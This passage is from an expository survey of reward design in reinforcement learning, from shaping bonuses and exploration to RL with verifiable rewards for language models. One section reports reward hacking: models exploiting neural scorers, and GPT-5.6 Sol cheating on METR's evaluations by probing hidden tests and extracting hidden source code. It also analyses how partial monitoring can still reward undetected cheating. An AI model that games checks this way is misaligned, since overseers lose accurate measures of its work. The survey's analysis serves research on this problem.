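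An agent can also be limited by the length of its life. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent can get food from either of two boxes, but only in the moment after opening it. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward they found gives −0.01 for standing in front of a half-open box, compared with −0.05 for ordinary hunger. The agent therefore practises opening boxes long before they contain food, and is ready when the food appears. If the reward for opening boxes is too high, the agent neglects eating.

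Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in this task, simulating agent lifetimes with each one. The agent's score doesn't account for the experience used in that search, which was far more than the agent had. A good internal reward can therefore contain a lot of knowledge about the world and the agent. A later paper by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusts the internal reward during the agent's life, using the experience the agent gains.

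### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A badly chosen bonus can distract an agent from its task, as it did when Bob paced the corridor in the opening section. In an early experiment, an agent that earned rewards for progress while learning to ride a bicycle learned to ride in a loop. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses that are safe in this respect. The opening section introduced their formula, in which every state s has a potential Φ(s) and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

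γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any history that starts in state s₀, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. Bob gets this total whatever he does, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

Suppose Bob walks from the desk through one corridor square to the coffee machine, where his cup fills automatically, and then back. He delivers the cup on his fourth step, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Alice considers two bonuses. The naive one adds 1 for each step towards the machine and subtracts nothing for stepping back. The other uses potentials of 0 at the desk, 1 in the corridor, 2 at the machine, 3 in the corridor with a full cup, and 0 once the attempt has ended. The table shows Bob's return with a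 discount factor of 0.9.

| Behaviour | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the coffee | 0.73 | 2.63 | 0.73 |
| Pace between desk and corridor forever | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, pacing is worth twice as much as delivering coffee. With potentials, a step into the corridor earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back loses 1. That loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and the cycle earns nothing. On the delivery route, the bonuses at the first three steps encourage Bob, and the last step subtracts the same discounted total.

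Ng and colleagues also proved that adding a potential-based reward and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes that are safe in every environment. Any other change can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, so a designer who uses one has to know something about the environment that rules this out.

Alice can give Bob exactly the same help without changing his reward, as Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved. Suppose one Bob uses Q-learning with the bonus, while his twin gets no bonus but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. At each step, a Q-learner corrects its estimate by a fraction of its error. The first Bob's error is

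r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and his twin's is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are equal, so after the same experience the twin's estimates are still higher by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so if the two choose actions by comparing estimates, they behave identically. An observer couldn't tell from their behaviour alone whether Alice had put her knowledge into the reward or the prior.

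Potential-based bonuses would not have helped the foraging bird. They let an agent reach the best policy sooner, but the bird plans perfectly under its faulty model and still gets stuck, so it needs a reward that changes which plan looks best to it. Singh and colleagues add that such a bonus has less influence as the agent learns, whereas the bird has to keep exploring for its whole life.

### Exploration bonuses and memory

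The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge made the need for exploration widely known. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and pick up a key before scoring any points. Early deep learning agents did well on many Atari games but scored close to zero on this one. Later agents that sought out unfamiliar situations solved it. The scoring rules hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the agents. But the later agents often also had much more training, so these results aren't a controlled comparison.

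In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) compared six network architectures, one without memory, under two exploration bonuses and with no bonus. The E3B bonus rewards the agent at every step according to how unusual its observation is within the current episode. NovelD rewards the agent only when it first reaches an observation in an episode, and only if that observation is sufficiently novel. All agents used the same learning algorithm and settings, and each result is an average over ten runs.

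In the first task, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. If it steps off the path, it goes back to the start, but the path stays the same, so it can succeed by remembering where it stepped off. The table gives the share of episodes in which a trained agent reached the goal. GRU is an older type of recurrent network, while RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs. The last three columns give results with a changed reward and no exploration bonus.

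| Architecture | Success reward only | With E3B | Penalty for falling | Reward for progress | Reward for revisiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The first two columns show the same pattern as Alice's bonus and notebook. Replacing GRU with RetNet raises success by 0.02, and giving GRU the bonus raises it by 0.04, but doing both raises it by 0.42. The bonus makes an agent without memory worse, because the agent explores but can't use what it finds.

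In the second task, the agent has to find an object near the start, remember it and choose the matching side at a distant junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. The E3B bonus brought the architectures closer together. GRU rose from 0.50 to 0.92 and RetNet from 0.49 to 0.91, while Mamba-2, which already scored 0.86 without the bonus, didn't clearly benefit. The agent has to remember only one of two possibilities, so any architecture with memory can succeed once it has learned to look for the object.

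In the third task, the agent sees ten symbols on a fixed schedule and has to repeat them in reverse order. There is nothing to explore, and neither bonus made a substantial difference. GRU succeeded in 90% of episodes and RetNet in none. RetNet was one of the two best architectures on the invisible path task, so a ranking of memory architectures on one task can be badly wrong on another.

All three tasks reward only success, so the frequency of reward can't explain why the bonus had such different effects. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the difference by what a reward machine would have to store to issue the rewards. For the invisible path, one state is enough, because the machine only has to detect that the agent has reached the goal. The reward therefore gives no direct feedback on whether the agent remembers the path, and the result depends heavily on how well the agent's architecture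 retains information without that feedback. For the junction, the machine has to store which object appeared, and for the symbols, it has to store the whole sequence.

They tested this explanation by changing the reward on the invisible path. A reward of 0.1 for each step of progress, which directly encourages the agent to remember the path, raised RetNet to 0.75 without any bonus. Adding the E3B bonus lowered it to 0.61. A reward for re-entering familiar squares, which teaches nothing useful, reduced every architecture with memory to 0.07 or less, and E3B restored RetNet to 0.55.

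Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that what a reward supervises matters more than how often it arrives. The evidence supports this, but the two rewards also differ in size. Each reward for progress is 128 times as large as each reward for revisiting a square, so E3B's bonus may have outweighed the revisiting reward much more easily.

The penalty for falling shows that agents can fail to learn the best policy even when the reward specifies it correctly. Each step off the path subtracts 1/128 from the reward. An agent that follows the path never incurs this penalty, so Malegaonkar and colleagues treat the best policy as unchanged. But an agent that doesn't know the path has to risk falling to find it. Every architecture learned to stay on safe squares until time ran out, with a success rate of zero. Adding either bonus brought the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to between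 0.55 and 0.59. NovelD's bonus per step was only about a third the size of the penalty, so it didn't work simply by outweighing the penalty.

The experiments used one learning algorithm, small worlds and a few discrete actions. The formal part of the paper explains why a bonus makes no difference in the third task. The explanation of why the other two tasks differ is an interpretation of the results.

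### One agent for many domains

Other experiments keep the agent fixed and change the task. If an agent needs new settings for every task, its designers supply part of each solution. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested a single configuration of an agent called Dreamer on more than 150 tasks in eight domains. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

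Dreamer has three neural networks: a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to reconstruct the observation from it. It also learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The critic estimates the value of each situation, and the actor chooses actions. Both learn from imagined sequences of up to 16 steps that the world model generates, so Dreamer can practise without acting in the environment.

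According to the preprint, Dreamer did better in every domain than PPO, a widely used general-purpose algorithm also run with fixed settings. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and similar worlds, Dreamer learned more from 100 million frames than earlier agents had from a billion. It also outperformed many methods designed for a single domain. Each Dreamer agent trained on one GPU.

Dreamer's best-known result is in the video game Minecraft, where the player has to obtain 12 items in sequence, ending with a diamond. Experienced people need about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, while the algorithms it was compared with never got beyond an iron pickaxe. An earlier agent, VPT, had found diamonds after learning from recordings of human players and training on 720 GPUs for nine days. Dreamer trained for the same time on one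 GPU, without human data. This shows that human data isn't necessary, but the comparison doesn't measure exactly how much the world model saves, because the two agents had different sets of actions and Dreamer played with a modified rule for breaking blocks. The rule was modified because agents that explore randomly have difficulty keeping a key pressed.

Hafner and colleagues also removed one component at a time, which gives more direct evidence about what Dreamer's performance depends on. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the world model's codes. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction, which doesn't use reward. Reward still determined what the actor was trained to achieve, but Dreamer learned to represent its world mostly from observations. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where Bob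 learned far more about his office from watching where his actions led than from a signal of success.

Other components mattered too, including a method for scaling returns so that one setting works for both large and small rewards. Each was essential for some tasks and made little difference to others. On two tasks, Hafner and colleagues also enlarged Dreamer's networks from 12 million to 400 million parameters while keeping the rewards unchanged. The larger networks scored higher and needed less experience.

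Removing a component shows only that this particular agent needs it. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes a related agent that learns a world model without reconstructing images. Given the same million steps, it did better than Dreamer on tasks where the important objects are small, such as moving a fingertip to a tiny target. A model that reconstructs whole images can easily fail to capture a few crucial pixels. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) also omits reconstruction and keeps most of Dreamer's other settings. Other training signals can therefore replace reconstruction for learning useful codes.

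### A learning rule that a machine discovered

People designed the learning rules of all these agents. Junhyuk Oh and co-authors (*Nature*, 2025) instead used an automated search to find one. A population of agents learned in many environments, and the search adjusted the rule they used to update their policies and predictions so that they would collect more reward. The resulting rule outperformed existing rules on a standard set of Atari games. It also outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used in the search.

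The discovered rule and its competitors were tested with the same rewards in the Atari games, so those rewards can't explain the rule's advantage. But the rule itself came from a search for higher reward. As in the optimal reward problem, one search runs inside another, but here the outer search changes how the agent learns instead of what it learns from. A new agent that starts with the discovered rule benefits from the whole population's experience before receiving any reward itself. In an experiment on that agent alone, the rule would count as part of the agent, even though it also depends on the rewards that earlier agents received. People still had to choose the environments and decide which kinds of rule the search could consider.

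## Language models trained on a reward for correct answers

A language model starts with far more prior knowledge than an agent with a discovered learning rule. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which includes computer programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems. They can then train it further with a reward for correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because the reward is so simple and the prior knowledge so extensive, researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

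### How the training works

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model reads a question and writes several solutions, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known answer, or runs a program against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The learning algorithm makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the wrong solutions less likely.

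The model's actions are tokens, and its state is the question plus everything it has written so far. This state contains the whole history, so a reward for the final answer is Markov.

Many developers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which scores each solution against the others for the same question. A solution with reward r gets the score

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

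where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same score, even if some of the steps were mistakes that happened not to matter.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 has only a 15% chance of containing at least one correct solution. When it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%. Like Bob at the lock, the model needs a prior that sometimes succeeds before the reward can improve it.

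### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), later published in *Nature*. The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and skipped the usual step of training it on solutions written by people. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, but it didn't specify how to reason.

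At each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The solutions grew much longer during training, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

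DeepSeek's final model, R1, also learned from selected example solutions and from rewards based on preferences. The table compares the two.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

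R1-Zero did about as well as R1 in mathematics and better in science, but much worse at following instructions and giving answers that users would like. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single solution. Its reward for correct answers didn't penalise these faults.

As with AlphaZero, a reward that specified no strategy led to sophisticated problem-solving, but this doesn't show where the strategies came from. The model wrote about 5.3 million solutions during training, and each right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit, so the checker supplied less than a megabyte of information about correctness. That much information can do a lot if it selects among things the model can already do, but it would be very little for learning mathematics and programming from scratch.

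DeepSeek-AI also credits the pretrained model, which it says already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. The developers also changed the agent during the run. After about 8,200 steps they doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The reward stayed the same, so it can't explain the jump.

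### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out what a model could already do before training, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Its average over single attempts would make the problem look almost impossible for it.

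Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of ten test problems 1% of the time, and training raises this rate to 90% for eight of them but lowers it to 0 for the other two.

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 72% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but there are two problems it can no longer solve.

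*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The starting models were pretrained models or, outside mathematics, models that had also learned to follow instructions. In all three areas, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when they had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem and one correct answer was enough. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the training questions from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but lowered it with 256.

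Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that the models rarely solved. On a test of school mathematics, the pretrained model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

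Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the models they started from. The starting models could also solve nearly every AIME problem that the trained models solved. The pretrained model also assigned the trained model's solutions a high probability compared with its own solutions, although this comparison used only two problems. For these models, the evidence is strong that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. It doesn't rule out that more training could do more, a question Yue and colleagues leave open.

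They also compared six learning algorithms on the same questions. The gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the pretrained model's pass@256 was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so the choice of algorithm hardly affected it. But a model trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a stronger model's solutions, beat its pretrained version at every number of attempts. A stronger model's solution contains thousands of tokens that the student might never have produced, whereas a reward only scores what the student wrote.

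### The same reward for two models

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, kept the reward fixed and changed the pretrained model. Their task was Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same algorithm for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

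Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on a small set of example solutions that contained them, and then applied the same reward. This time, Llama improved as much as Qwen.

The examples probably helped Llama because they showed these habits, not because they showed correct answers or got it to write longer solutions. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones, while examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at about 30 to 35%. Further pretraining on mathematical text chosen for these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, without any examples from the game.

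This is the clearest measurement of the prior's contribution, because the task, reward and algorithm stayed the same. Changing the model's habits roughly doubled its gain from the reward, though this result comes from one game and two small models. The reward also mattered. When Llama started with all four habits, learned from examples, training on the reward strengthened the two that helped in Countdown, checking and backtracking, and weakened the other two.

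### Gains from random rewards

If a pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs, even a bad reward might bring some of it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. They measured how much its score changed on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| A solution earns 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
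|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts some answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the gain from it must come from the model and the learning algorithm. The gain from rewarding wrong answers is less surprising given that a solution must contain a readable answer to earn the reward, and that rewarding solutions merely for containing a boxed answer already brought a sizeable gain.

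Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little from random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and some got worse, although OLMo improved clearly when the reward was for correct answers. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Math often writing code as part of its reasoning, even though it can't run the code. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of solutions with code to around 90% or more, even with random rewards.

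Greater use of code can't explain the whole gain from the random reward. The figures imply an initial score of 49.4%. If every solution had used code, and code solutions had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. With the random reward, it rose by 21.4 points.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how rewards assigned by coin toss can change a model in a consistent direction. GRPO stops raising a token's probability in an update once it has grown by a certain factor, for example 1.2. With that limit, a token's probability can rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. They argue that this favours whatever the model already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies are good.

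### Whether the model had seen the test

A more mundane explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial text. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the questions and answered 2.4% correctly. Qwen completed none of the questions on a test published after its release.

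Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. With a reward for correct answers, Qwen improved steadily and went beyond what the pretrained model could do. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers also found that, even before training, Qwen did much better without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to that level.

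Memorisation is therefore a good explanation for much of what happened on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, whose questions are more recent than the models' training data, support this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also identifies layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it counts any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, and the model may have genuinely improved on some of them.

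Memorisation may not explain all the gains from random rewards, though. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another model family. Wu and colleagues found that Llama could complete very few of the MATH-500 questions, so its gains probably don't come from memory. Chen and colleagues also dispute the explanation based on GRPO's limit. They calculate that the limit has very little direct effect on learning and mainly makes the model's answers less varied, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They also cite experiments by Oertell and co-authors in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

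The experiments conflict about which models benefit and why, but none shows that correctness doesn't matter in general. On new problems, performance depended heavily on what was rewarded, although scores on a familiar test can rise a lot even when the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

### New abilities or better selection

The runs in these studies were fairly short, and longer training might produce abilities that the pretrained model lacks. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and report finding strategies that the pretrained models did not produce even in many attempts. But in a later post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA reports that gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance then stagnated or began to fall.

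NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, increases the number of attempts per question. This could help the model learn from solutions it rarely finds, even though the reward is the same. If a model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains it 1.6% of the time, while a group of 512 contains it 40% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create abilities by improving the individual steps of a solution. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and the model gets each of them right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 36% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model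 beyond what it could do after pretraining.

Whether the ability in this example is new depends on how "ability" is defined. The pretrained model could already do every step, so in principle it could have written the solution, but in practice nobody would ever have seen it do so. People who say that training only selects existing abilities are right about the steps, but training does create a new ability if the word means something the model can be relied on to do.

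Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed recent evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained on verifiable rewards write solutions together. When the models' first choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the pretrained model continued. The table gives the share of 120 AIME problems solved in a single attempt.

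| Who writes the solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 10.0% |
| Pretrained model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Pretrained model, with the trained model's choices where the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens in the joint solutions, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Supplying just the opening word that the trained model nearly always uses recovered about a third of the gain. On this evidence, the pretrained model can write nearly all of a good solution if a small share of the tokens is supplied for it.

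Those decisions still contain something the pretrained model lacked. When Zhang and colleagues started with "Alright" and then used the pretrained model's first choice at every disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. They also tried sharpening, a method that makes a model's likely solutions even more likely without any training. If a model had only two possible solutions, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their version would change these to about 0.84 and 0.16. Sharpening helped a little on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on AIME. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit either. Although the trained model chose only 4% of the tokens, a joint solution averaged about 6,200 tokens, so it contained roughly 250 of the trained model's choices.

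The joint solutions were also more varied than the trained model's. Over 256 attempts, they solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and suggests that the higher accuracy is possible without this narrowing.

In these models, pretraining supplied most of the ability, and training on correct answers added a fairly small number of very important decisions. The claim that this training merely amplifies what a model already prefers is therefore too strong, at least for hard problems, and the claim that reward builds reasoning from scratch has even less support. Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with a model of 4 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' models had at most 32 billion, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero has 671 billion. These experiments can't rule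 out that much longer training of much larger models would change how much each stage contributes.

### Passing the check without doing the task

All of these models learn to pass a check, and passing it may differ from doing the task, as with the camera that accepted empty cups. DeepSeek's developers chose fixed rules for R1-Zero's reward partly for this reason. They had found that when another neural network scores a model's solutions, the model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes during long training runs. They needed such scorers to judge R1's general helpfulness, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use led to this exploitation.

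A rule that compares final answers is harder to exploit, but it doesn't check the reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests the reasoning of models trained on such a rule in two ways. The first test cuts a model's reasoning short at various points and records how much its answer changes. If the answer stays the same with most of the reasoning removed, the reasoning had little effect on it. In the second test, another model reads the reasoning and predicts the answer, once with the question and once without. If its prediction changes, the reasoning was not complete enough to support the answer by itself. The study finds that rewarding correct answers does not ensure reasoning that passes either test.

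Whether this is a failure depends on what Alice wanted. If she needs only the answer, the checker measured the right thing. If she intends to read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, the reward left out something she wanted. Nobody tricked the checker, and the gap would remain even if it judged every answer correctly.

A more serious gap arises when a model passes without solving the problem. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests,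 and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

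Results for the same behaviour therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, depending only on what the checker accepts. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

This was an evaluation, so the model received no reward for cheating and did not learn from it. The evaluation also doesn't show that training caused the cheating. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. But a developer who used a similar checker in training would reward any cheating it missed.

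Catching some of the cheating may not be enough to prevent this. Suppose an honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a cheating one 90% of the time, and that a monitor catches half of the cheating and marks it as failure. Cheating then still succeeds 45% of the time, so training favours it. The monitor would have to catch more than about 56% of the cheating for honest attempts to succeed more often. Training would also strengthen the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses, making the monitor less effective over time. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and says it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

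## Proposals for a reinforcement learning theory centred on the agent

Experiments such as the comparison of Qwen with Llama show that one model gained more than another from the same reward, but we can't predict from them how much a third would gain. Predicting this would require a theory of agents that relates what an agent can achieve to its memory, prior knowledge and way of learning. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that three habits of thought have held back such a theory.

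### The three dogmas

The first dogma is the focus on environments rather than agents. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no comparable model of an agent. Q-learning can't serve as one because it is a single learning method, whereas a Markov decision process describes a whole family of problems. Abel and colleagues think that without a standard model of an agent, it is hard even to define the difference between "model-based" and "model-free" agents, or to study limits on memory and computing power in general. They want researchers to agree on such a model and to look for laws that hold for all agents, with help from psychology, biology and other fields.

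The second dogma is that learning is the search for a solution. For example, an agent learning to play Go can stop learning once it has mastered the game. Abel and colleagues would rather treat learning as adaptation that need never end. They admit that it is unclear how to judge an agent's progress when there is no best solution to compare it with.

They would drop the first two dogmas entirely but keep the third, the reward hypothesis, in a qualified form. They concede that it hardly counts as a dogma, since researchers state it openly and it has led to many of the field's best results. But they think a designer who writes a Markov reward should know that her goal has to satisfy the five axioms, and should be open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints or logical formulas.

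Much of the theory about agents uses a minimal model that Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian introduced in 1994, which defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. But this is only a history-based policy, and it leaves out what Bob remembers, what he knew at the start and how he learns.

### What a small memory costs

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) studies an agent with more internal detail. The agent can't store its whole history, so it keeps a short summary of its situation, which it updates after each observation. It also keeps a table with an estimated value for each combination of summary and action. Its form of Q-learning overestimates the value of actions the agent has rarely tried, which leads the agent to try them. The agent also plans further ahead as it gains experience.

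Any short summary treats some different histories as the same. The distortion is the largest gap between the best achievable values of the same action after two such histories. For example, Bob's summary might omit how full the coffee machine is. If fetching coffee is worth 8.00 when the machine is full and 7.98 when it is nearly empty, and no other omission creates a larger gap, his distortion is 0.02.

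With rewards between 0 and 1, Dong and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward per step eventually falls short of the best possible by at most four times the distortion, or 0.08 for Bob. In some environments, every policy based on the summary loses at least the distortion itself, so the bound is within a factor of four of the best guarantee for such policies. When the distortion is zero, the total loss over T steps grows no faster than

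(√(SA) + τ) × T^(4/5) + SA × T^(1/5) + τ⁵

apart from constants and logarithms. Here S is the number of possible summaries, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how long the average reward of the best summary-based policy takes to settle. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear, so the agent can learn in a world far too complex for it to represent.

Their example is a service station with room for one customer, who pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always takes one step. Slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Fewer customers come if any of the last twelve waited a long time. Always serving fast is best and earns $0.50 per step on average. The agent eventually learns that fast service brings more business, even though its summary records only whether a customer is present. Two simpler agents never give up slow service.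 One assumes that customers will keep arriving at the same rate. The other tries fast service now and then, which costs money but barely improves the station's reputation, because that depends on the slowest of the last twelve services.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Values add up rewards over many steps, while the bound limits the loss at each step, so a distortion of only 0.25 makes the bound uninformative. Even with no distortion, the leading term implies that halving the average loss takes 32 times as long. The designer also has to choose the summary, and the theorem gives no method for finding a good one. Because the agent computes its reward from the summary, the summary has to record everything the reward depends on.

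### The price of information

An agent also has to decide what is worth finding out. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, let the designer choose a learning target, such as the identity of the best action, and a policy that the agent could follow if it knew the target. Provided that the agent's uncertainty about the target never increases, they prove that

expected loss ≤ √(I × (Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_T)) + loss of the target policy

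Here I is the number of bits the agent needs to learn about the target. The information ratio, Γ, is the square of the reward the agent expects to lose at a step by not following the target policy, divided by the number of bits it gains. If Bob expects to lose 0.5 and gain 0.25 bits, the ratio is 0.5² / 0.25 = 1.

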